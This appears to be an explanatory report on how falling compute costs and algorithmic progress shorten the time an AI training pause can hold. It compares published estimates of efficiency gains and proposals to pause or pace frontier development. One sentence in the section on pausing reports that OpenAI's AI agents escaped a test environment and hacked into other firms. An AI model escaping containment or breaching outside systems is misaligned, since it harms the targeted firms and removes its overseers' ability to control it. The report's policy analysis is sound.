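# Algorithmic and Hardware Progress, Effective Compute Growth, and How Long AI Development Pauses Can Last

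## Effective compute and what it means for a pause to last

Training an AI system of a given ability gets cheaper every year. Researchers find better algorithms and prepare better data, so the same ability takes less computation, and chipmakers sell hardware that does more computation per dollar. A pause in AI development that limits the size of training runs may therefore prevent a dangerous system from being trained one year but allow it a few years later. How long a pause can last depends on how fast these costs fall and whether the pause itself slows their fall.

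### Training compute and pretraining loss

One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total FLOP that its developers spent on training it. For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula 6ND for training compute, N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the 6 by counting operations. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the well-known model Chinchilla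 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula puts its training compute at about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The first effect of more compute is better prediction. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a text. Its pretraining loss is the average of −ln(p) on text it has not seen, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model with a loss of 2.08 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens, since ln 8 ≈ 2.08, and its perplexity is therefore 8. Loss is the natural log of perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), treats this number as the key to the whole field's progress because, in his view, most other techniques only harness what pretraining has produced.

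Jared Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. This stage includes reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and developers reward success. Kaplan, now chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, still calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining.

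The basic scaling relation links compute to loss. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when a developer divides the compute well between model size and data, loss follows a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

The constant C₀ depends on details such as how the text is cut into tokens, and it matters less than the exponent. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of 11%. For the model with a loss of 2.08, the loss would drop to 1.85 and the perplexity from 8 to about 6.4. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, or roughly a million times. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude in compute, but it must flatten out before loss reaches zero.

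Small changes in loss can go with large changes in what a model can do, so these returns may be better than they look. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's published figures, which the company measured on its own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, or less than 0.1 in total from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to the models of last winter. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

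### Algorithmic progress as a shift of the curve

The power law describes one way of training, and changing the method shifts the curve. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues, provides an example. It reported experiments with over 400 models and concluded that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

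On a plot of capability against training compute, an improvement like this shifts the curve to the left, because reaching any given capability now takes less compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, defines software progress as this shift, and most people use "algorithmic progress" to mean the size of the shift per year. The name is a little misleading, because most estimates count better data along with better algorithms. The size of the shift from a single improvement is its compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches with 10²³ FLOP a capability that used to take 3 × 10²³, its compute-equivalent gain is 3.

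Effective compute puts the two sources of capability into one quantity:

E = A × C

C is training compute and A is the efficiency gained since a reference date, when A equals 1. Suppose efficiency triples every year. Two years after the reference date, A is 9, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute, E, of 9 × 10²⁵. It should match a run nine times as large that uses the methods of the reference date. E replaces C in the scaling relation, so a developer who bought no more chips would still see loss fall by about 5% a year at that rate (3^−0.05 ≈ 0.95).

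The formula is somewhat oversimplified. It assumes that the old and new curves are parallel, so that an improvement is worth the same factor to a small run as to a large one. Epoch AI warns that this may be false. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain changes with the size of the run, usually growing with it. For those improvements, A has to be specified for a given scale. A also differs between developers at any given moment, since some have better methods and data than others.

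Yearly factors are easier to grasp as halving times. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year, it halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. For g = 3, that is about 7.6 months.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to halve | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 20.5 months | 5.7 years |
| 2× | 12 months | 3.3 years |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 1.4 years |
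| 10× | 3.6 months | 1 year |

Published estimates for language models mostly come to several times a year, with error bars that run well past both ends of this table.

### Catching up and pushing ahead

When the line relating capability to compute shifts left, a developer can match an existing model with less compute, or use the same compute to build a better model than any that exists. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress consists of the efficiency gains that let the leading developers reach capabilities no model has had before. The two are the same size on a diagram with parallel lines, and many discussions treat them as one number.

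Catch-up progress should be kept separate from progress at the frontier because some of the methods that reach a capability with the least compute work only when a stronger model already exists. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took 3% of the compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold for a follower, but distillation does much less for a developer training the first model of its kind. The most direct way to measure progress is to pick a capability and track how much compute successive models need to reach it, and this method captures catch-up almost by definition.

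During a pause, catch-up progress determines how soon a smaller developer, or one working in secret, can build what the leaders had when the pause began. Frontier progress determines whether anyone can develop a capability that did not exist then, which is usually what supporters of a pause most want to prevent.

### From a six-month pause to pacing

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, in March 2023, and it had gathered 27,565 signatures by early May. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. When people worried about AI held an online debate on pausing later that year, the organisers could find nobody to defend a plain six-month pause, according to Astral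 Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other firms, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, staff of the leading developers published another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 names. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask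 anyone to slow down yet.

Mowshowitz thinks the change of word was deliberate and let people sign who would not have signed a call for a pause. A pause temporarily halts the development of AI systems above a stated limit. Pacing is broader, since a developer can pace by slowing down as well as by halting. *How to pace the US frontier*, written by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a week after the letter, takes pacing to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. The group treats a temporary pause as a stopgap until rules exist under which training can resume.

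### What a pause can limit, and for how long

A pause can target either factor in E = A × C. The simplest design is a training-compute cap, which forbids runs above a stated number of FLOP. It limits C but lets A keep growing. Limits on chips, through export bans or monitoring of large clusters, restrict C less directly by limiting the hardware people can train on. A government could instead slow A by restricting algorithmic research. Or it could restrict experiment compute, which developers use to test ideas rather than to train the final model. AI Futures Project would do this by requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute to serve outside customers.

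Another approach is to limit model quality directly. Pachocki proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would agree not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such a limit does not loosen as A grows, because a better algorithm only lets a developer reach the same limit with less compute. However, post-training can keep improving a model while its pretraining loss stays the same, so a limit on pretraining loss does not prevent all capability gains. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but think a durable slowdown will need other limits too. They also worry about overhang, meaning unused algorithms, chips or methods that would let capability rise quickly once someone lifts or breaks the limit.

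Durability here means how long a pause keeps anyone from reaching a stated capability. A cap can remain law for years after someone has built a system with that capability without exceeding the cap. Matthew Barnett, a participant in the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten describes, had the opposite worry, that a pause might outlast its purpose, and pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent.

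A cap in FLOP limits the size of a training run, but a run of the same size can produce a more powerful model as algorithms improve. The 2023 letter set the limit at systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Nine days later, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) set it at models "larger than GPT-4". The distinction hardly matters for a six-month pause: if efficiency triples each year, a run of GPT-4's size gains a factor of 1.7 in effective compute. Over five years it gains a factor of 243, so a limit on size would allow models far more powerful than GPT-4.

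A limit in dollars weakens faster than a limit on computation, because hardware price-performance, the computation that a dollar of hardware buys, also rises. If price-performance improved 1.4-fold a year, a figure used only for illustration, on top of the threefold gain in efficiency, the cost of a fixed capability would fall 4.2-fold each year and halve in under six months.

A pause can be enforced only above the detection limit, which is the smallest training run or chip cluster that inspectors can reliably find. Developers can carry out smaller runs even if the law bans them. An Astral Codex Ten essay considers the extreme case of a ban on any computer bigger than a laptop. Nobody could train a good AI on laptops when the ban began, but training methods and laptops would both keep improving until a laptop was enough, which the essay says could take a few decades. A government would then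 have to restrict ordinary computers or accept that the pause was over.

Suppose a pause caps compute at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP to reach on the day the pause begins. Algorithmic progress then has to close a hundredfold gap before the capability can be reached under the cap. That takes 11.4 years if algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 1.5 each year, 4.2 years if it improves by a factor of three, and two years if it improves by a factor of ten.

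All three figures are based on the assumption that research continues under the cap as it did before, which is disputed. Astral Codex Ten expected a pause to slow algorithmic progress only very slightly, because researchers would have fewer big models to test new ideas on. The effect could be larger if, as Epoch AI suggests, much of the measured progress came from a handful of scale-dependent improvements, whose gains grew because training runs grew. A cap would stop that growth, and the hundredfold gap would then take longer to close than past rates suggest.

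## How fast algorithms improve, estimated from published models

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from published models. They record each model's training compute, capability and release date. Capability has risen faster than the growth in compute can explain, and they attribute the unexplained part to algorithmic progress. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out, economists estimate productivity the same way, as the growth in output that more labour and capital do not account for. In both fields, any error in the other figures ends up in the estimate.

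The first estimates came from image recognition. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown re-ran well-known models and found that matching AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012, now took 44 times less compute. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* later estimated that the compute image models need to reach a given level of performance halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

Most estimates for language models use one of two methods. Some researchers fit an equation that relates capability to compute and time. Others pick a level of capability and draw a line through the models that reached it with the least compute.

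### A scaling law with a time term

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from the scaling law of the Chinchilla team, in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. They added the date:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt)

E is the loss that would remain for a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text. The term with N is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from limited text. A and B set how large these extra losses are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as a developer adds parameters or text. t is the number of years from a reference date, and the constants a and b set how quickly the extra losses shrink each year when size and text stay the same.

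To get from these constants to a rate of progress, compare two models with the same N and D, one of which came out t years later. The later model loses less to limited text, by exactly as much as if its developer had kept the old methods and used e^(bt/β) times the text. The effective amount of text therefore grows at a rate of b/β a year, and effective model size grows at a/α. Since training compute is about 6ND, the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute:

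g = a/α + b/β

The compute needed for a fixed loss halves every (ln 2)/g years. For example, if effective text doubled every 12 months and effective size every 28 months, the compute needed would halve every 8.4 months.

The team gathered results for over 400 language models on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. About 231 of the models had all the necessary figures. The main analysis used at most three models from any paper, so that near-duplicates would not make the result look too certain. The team then tried around 90 variants of the equation, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. The variant they chose sets E to zero, because the data could not determine its value precisely, and explains about 91% of the variation in the losses held back for testing.

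In the first version of their paper, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. An update to the data widened the interval, and the published version gives a halving time of about 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. This corresponds to a yearly fall in the compute needed of about 3×, with an interval of 1.5× to 64×.

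The study covers only pretraining, and it cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. The trend, if extended from 2014 to 2023, implies that better methods were worth as much as 22,000 times more compute. Ho and colleagues are wary of that number because they see no gain of even 10,000 times in their data. They also tested whether the pace of progress had changed by splitting the data at each year from 2016 to 2020. Only the 2017 split showed a pronounced speed-up, but they did not consider it strong evidence that progress had accelerated.

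Because developers adopted better methods and larger training runs at the same time, it is also hard to tell from a regression which of them lowered the loss.

### Allowing for differences between developers

The equation gives all developers in a given year the same efficiency, which is clearly false. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) showed that this can bias the estimate in either direction, because developers decide how much compute and text to use after seeing how good their methods are.

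If the developers with the best methods also use the most text, the fit attributes some of the gains from those methods to text. The estimate of β is then too large, and the estimated rate of progress, b/β, is too small. But a developer with better methods might outperform others with a modest amount of text and see no reason to collect more. In that case, the estimate of β is too small and progress looks faster than it was.

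Some evidence supports the second case. Experiments that vary the amount of text while keeping the methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Since β is in the denominator, a first-pass correction would make estimated progress nine times slower, lengthening the halving time from eight months to six years. Whitfill warns that the two values could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

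Whitfill also ran simulations with the real dates and dataset sizes and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression's estimate was 16.5% a year when better methods tended to go with more text (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when they tended to go with less (a correlation of −0.5). The exact numbers depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, conceded in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI that this was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". However, the essay also lists a later estimate by Whitfill and two colleagues, which is again 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 2× to 40×.

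One remedy is to include the developer as a variable in the regression. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. In their equation, a model's score depends on its training compute, its release period, its developer and a remainder specific to the model. The period effect captures the progress that all developers shared. Between early 2023 and late 2024, that progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in training compute, which would be about 3.5× a year if the rate had been constant.

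In the regression, the whole gain comes before the middle period (October 2023 to June 2024), with no further gain after it. When the sample includes only ten major developers, the shared gain over the full span drops to about 2.2×, which is small enough to be due to chance, so I would not rely heavily on the 3.5× estimate.

The differences between developers were much larger than the shared gain. Microsoft's models did as well as small developers' models would have with about 61 times the compute, while DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3 times. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. Accounting for the developer therefore removes only part of Whitfill's bias, since a company may also base each model's compute on how well its methods are working.

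Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate compute from methods in a different way. They first put 179 models on one capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's place on the scale, S, depends on its training compute C as follows:

S = k × ln C + b

Here k is the return to compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data (unrelated to the b in the earlier equation). If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The team estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe, so that better methods would not be mistaken for higher returns to compute. Among models that set new records for capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

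They made a second estimate from the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not these were the most capable. It was 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×, compared with a range of 1× to 50× for the 6× estimate.

Most of the uncertainty comes from k, the return to compute. The same data can give anything from under 3× to 20× a year, depending on how one estimates k. Only three model families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. Two of them give 4× to 5× a year, and the third, LLaMA 3.1, gives 20×, which the team could not explain. Estimating k from all models at once gives 2.7× to 3.5×, which the team expects to be too low because newer models have both more compute and better methods. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gives 20×.

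### The cheapest model at each level

The other method needs no equation for how capability depends on compute. Aaron Scher (2025) applied it to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

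The compute needed to reach a score of 20 falls 8.6-fold a year. This estimate starts with all the models that score at least 20, in order of release. It keeps the first model and each later one that used less compute than every model before it, which leaves 8 models out of 51. The slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates gives the yearly fall.

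Scher repeated this at every fifth point of the index. The median slope is 16× a year, a halving time of 2.9 months. A mean weighted toward the levels Scher trusted more is 57×, which the title rounds up to 60×. Most ways of filtering the data gave estimates between 10× and 100×.

The weighted mean, the higher figure, depends a good deal on the line for a score of 45. On that line, the compute needed appears to fall 30,000-fold a year, based on only six models released within seven months. Without it, the weighted mean would be about 25×. The median would hardly change, so 16× is the better summary of these data.

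Lines fitted to so few points can be badly wrong. Ho, Denain and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. Grok 4 was probably just an inefficient model, but a line through the two would imply a fivefold gain in a month, or about 240 million-fold in a year. When the team tried this method on their own capability scale, they got a median of 10× a year and a range from 2× to 400×. They put the result in an appendix because they trusted it less than their main estimate.

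Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of that paper, raised a similar objection to Scher's work. He suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models known for using a lot of compute, had set the starting points too high. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the median stayed at 16× while the weighted mean fell to 44×. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about the two models, but he still thought Scher's figures were too high for other reasons, such as newer models being better tuned to the benchmarks. He also agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up progress.

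Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba support a high rate of algorithmic progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. A tenfold fall in training compute over that time corresponds to about 40× a year. But the newer model takes more compute to run, because it writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers.

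Scher's overall forecast was that the compute needed to reach a given score would fall 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. To make this testable, Scher picked DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a September 2025 model trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and predicted that a year later someone would match its score of about 65 with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Shah disagreed with Scher about the method but made a similar prediction of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a fall of nearly 13×.

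These rates measure catch-up, which benefits from distillation and from followers already knowing the capability is achievable. Mertens and colleagues also find fast catch-up. The smallest training run that reached a modest MMLU-Pro score shrank by a factor of 50 among major developers, and by close to 8,000 when they included small developers, while the shared gain over the period was only 7.5×.

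### The price of running models

The price of using a model is public even when its training compute is secret. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the lowest prices per token from archived web pages between April 2024 and October 2025. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to get the cost of running it. For a given score on graduate-level science questions or competition mathematics, that cost fell by roughly 5× to 10× a year.

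Part of the fall came from cheaper hardware and part from companies cutting their margins. To remove the effect of margins, the team looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and offer as a service, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They then divided the yearly fall in prices by the yearly improvement in hardware price-performance. The remaining fall was 3.2× a year for the science questions (90% interval 1.5× to 6.8×) and 3.3× a year for the mathematics (1.4× to 7.9×).

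These figures come from models that improved on earlier ones in either score or price. Including all open-weight models lowers the figure to 1.9× for mathematics and 0.85× for science, meaning that the cost for science rose slightly. The team attributes this to many developers pursuing other goals, such as speed. The rate also depends on the level of performance. With proprietary models included and no adjustment for hardware, the cost of reaching the highest band of science scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest band.

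*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the 3× estimates from prices and pretraining as two measurements that agree. I think this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the studies cover different years and prices can fall without any savings in training compute. For example, a developer can lower prices by using a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, and training it for longer.

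### The estimates side by side

| Study | Period | Data | What it measures | Yearly rate | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | 231 models, loss on three text collections | Pretraining compute for a fixed loss | About 3× | 1.5× to 64× (90%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | Up to 2025 | 179 models on 38 benchmarks; three LLaMA families for the return to compute | Training compute for a fixed capability | 6× | 1× to 50× |
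| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most efficient models | Up to 2025 | Same | Same | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | About 80 models on a ten-benchmark index | Lowest training compute to reach each score | 16× (median), 60× (weighted mean) | 2× to 200× (80%, around a forecast of 20×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024–October 2025 | Prices of open-weight models on two benchmarks | Cost of running a model at a fixed score, after removing hardware gains | About 3× | 1.4× to 7.9× (90%, both benchmarks) |
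| Mertens and colleagues | October 2022–March 2025 | 809 models on MMLU-Pro | Efficiency gains shared by all developers | 7.5× in total, or about 3.5× a year | None given |

### Where the data are weak

Developers of the strongest models rarely disclose their training compute, so most of these studies rely on outside estimates. Errors in these estimates distort the line-drawing method most, because it selects the models with the lowest compute and so is likely to pick models whose compute was underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis put progress at about 200× a year, before Scher found that the compute figures for a couple of models were wrong.

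At the other end of the scale, Mertens and colleagues estimate GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, using one website's estimates for large proprietary models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out a year after GPT-4.5, the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If the website's figure is too high, the regression attributes too much of the progress at the frontier to compute. But the team repeated the analysis without the website's estimates and found the same broad pattern.

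Developers may also tune their models to the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks for which leading companies publish their scores with those for which they do not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, a modest difference compared with the frontier's advance of about 0.55 units a year, and not a statistically significant one. Scher's index has a related problem: it favours recent kinds of task, such as using software tools. Hardly anyone trained models for these tasks in 2023, so older models look weaker than they seemed at the time and newer ones look like a bigger advance.

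Distillation is harder to deal with, since a distilled model's training compute does not include the compute used to train the larger model. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis. Including them changed the result only from 6× to 5×, but companies often do not reveal which models are distilled. Scher deliberately kept them in, arguing that developers will use existing models to train new ones unless something stops them. Including them seems right for measuring catch-up progress, provided followers still have access to the leaders' models, but wrong for measuring frontier progress.

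Post-training can bias the estimates either way. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues leaves out its benefits, so it probably understates overall progress. Benchmark scores include the benefits, but the compute figures paired with them usually cover only pretraining, which understates the compute used to train newer models. Scher believes post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of the models, with exceptions such as Grok 4.

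Post-training can bring large gains. Epoch AI lists an efficiency gain of roughly 10× from the first reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks. Its list has only one yearly rate for post-training, an informal figure of 3× from Anthropic, given without explanation. Companies publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to estimate a reliable trend.

### A best guess of ten times a year

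Ho's 2026 essay estimates overall algorithmic progress, including post-training, at about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho acknowledges that the interval is itself uncertain. Most statistical estimates are lower, but they miss much of the progress from post-training.

Ho does not trust any single number and relies more on different methods all pointing to a rate of several times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4×. Ho also compares individual models. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had in 2020. It does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and extra training compute cannot be the reason. Ho used older GPT models, which show how scores on this exam rise with compute, to estimate how much more compute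 the old methods would have needed to reach the new score. Spread over the years between the two models, the gain is 2× to 5× a year.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach's reply to Ho, gives a much lower estimate of about 1.6× a year. This figure covers only algorithms, with data and model size held fixed, so both estimates could be right if better data accounts for much of the difference.

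Ho's interval is consistent with very different pause lengths. In the earlier example, the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and the capability needs a hundred times as much. If research continued at its old pace, the gap would close in 14 months at 50× a year and in more than six and a half years at 2×.

Policy papers tend to report only part of this uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× a year, which matches the interval in the first version of Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, not the much wider one in the published version. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3× to 60×. The top of that range is Scher's weighted mean, which measures catch-up rather than frontier progress.

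None of the studies in the table includes a model from 2026. They therefore miss the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February.

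## Where the efficiency gains come from

Studies of published models show roughly how fast the compute needed for a capability has fallen, but they cannot show why. Anson Ho describes the puzzle in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the essay that gave the 10×-a-year estimate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, the newer model should get about a million times as much out of its compute, but the two designs are not very different. Most of the gain may have come from better training data, or a few design changes may have become worth far more as training runs grew.

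A cap on training compute would stop only the efficiency gains that depend on larger runs, so the effect of a pause depends on what causes the gains. Researchers can measure how much each cause contributes only by training models themselves and changing one thing at a time.

### What single changes are worth

The most detailed experiments come from an MIT group led by Hans Gundlach, who also led the study of falling prices. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) begins with ablations, which test how much worse a system does when one part is removed. The group took a small Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, and swapped one modern component at a time for an older one. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

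Adam, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters during training, and a better way of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range each roughly doubled efficiency. Most of the other changes improved it by a factor of less than 1.5. Several common schedules for the size of the training steps performed about equally well.

The gains also overlapped. Four of the modern components together raised efficiency by 1.3×, whereas multiplying their individual gains, as if they were independent, would have given 3.5×. These figures come from *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 analysis by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Estimates that multiply the gains from separate papers are therefore likely to be too high.

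At this small scale, moving from the best design before the Transformer to a modern Transformer improved efficiency by 6.3×. The team did not test every innovation, so it also used rough figures from other research: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Together, the four gains multiply to about 60×. The trend that Ho and colleagues found in published models implies a gain of 22,000×, more than 350 times as large.

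### The Transformer's growing advantage

The older design is the LSTM, or long short-term memory network. It reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and plotted each model's loss against the compute it used. They estimated that no model could get below a loss of 1.9 on this text, so they subtracted 1.9 from each loss and fitted a power law to the remainder.

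The Transformer's line was steeper. To reach the same loss, it needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

A difference in slope makes the compute-equivalent gain grow with scale. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^−p for the LSTM and as C^−q for the Transformer. To match a Transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs compute in proportion to C^(q/p), so the gain is

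gain = k × C^(q/p − 1)

where k is a constant. If p and q are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the gain keeps growing for as long as both power laws hold. The two measured points imply that q/p − 1 is about 0.42, so ten times the compute makes the Transformer's advantage about 2.6 times as large.

The other changes did not show this scale dependence. A "Retro Transformer", with four components put back to older versions, had a scaling line with almost the same slope as the modern Transformer's. Adam and the older training rule it replaced also gave similar slopes. The scale dependence therefore seems to come from the Transformer itself, not from later refinements.

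A 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol gives some support for this, finding that Transformers also scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech. But several earlier studies, which Gundlach and colleagues also cite, found that changing the architecture or the optimizer hardly affects the slope.

### Balancing model size and data

The other scale-dependent change was a correction to the recommended balance between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a tenfold increase in compute be used to train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, the Chinchilla team concluded that model size and text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each.

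Gundlach and colleagues worked out the value of this correction without training any models. They assumed that the Chinchilla team's scaling law is true:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For a given amount of compute, a model that follows the 2020 advice would reach a certain loss. The gain is the ratio of that compute to the amount a developer would need to reach the same loss with the best split between parameters and training tokens.

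At around 10¹⁹ FLOP, the two recommendations nearly coincide, so the correction yields almost no gain. The paper's formula gives a gain of about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and 7× at 10²³ FLOP. These figures apply only to developers who followed the 2020 advice, and nobody knows how many did.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake lasted so long partly because it cost little until training runs became huge. Finding it was also expensive because it required a series of very large runs.

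### Extrapolating to the largest models

To compare these results with history, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that compute grew about 4.2× a year, as it did for notable models, and extended their fitted lines to each year's compute. The table shows the gains over an LSTM in the paper's first version, from November 2025, and in a later revision.

| Version and end year | LSTM to Transformer, with the 2020 split | Correcting the split | Other changes | Total |
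|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2023 | 725× | 3.7× | 2.6× | 6,930× |
| First version, 2025 | 846× | nearly 10× | about 2.5× | 21,400× |
| Revision, 2023 | 352× | 3.7× | about 2.6× | 3,360× |

Epoch AI presents a rate of 2.23× a year alongside a gain of over 20,000×, but the two figures cover different periods. The first version gives the yearly rate for the 11 years from 2012 to 2023. The total of 21,400× is for 2017 to 2025, when compute reached a little over 10²³ FLOP. Spread over those eight years, it comes to about 3.5× a year, which is higher because the switch from LSTMs falls at the start of the period.

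On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up about 90% of the total in each row. The first version's total is within a factor of 3.2 of the 22,000× from published models. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations could explain the difference.

The conclusions about runs of 10²³ FLOP extrapolate from experiments at least five orders of magnitude smaller. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the runs used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, or less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs. Nobody has trained an LSTM near the 10²³ scale to check the extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the scale dependence might itself change with scale.

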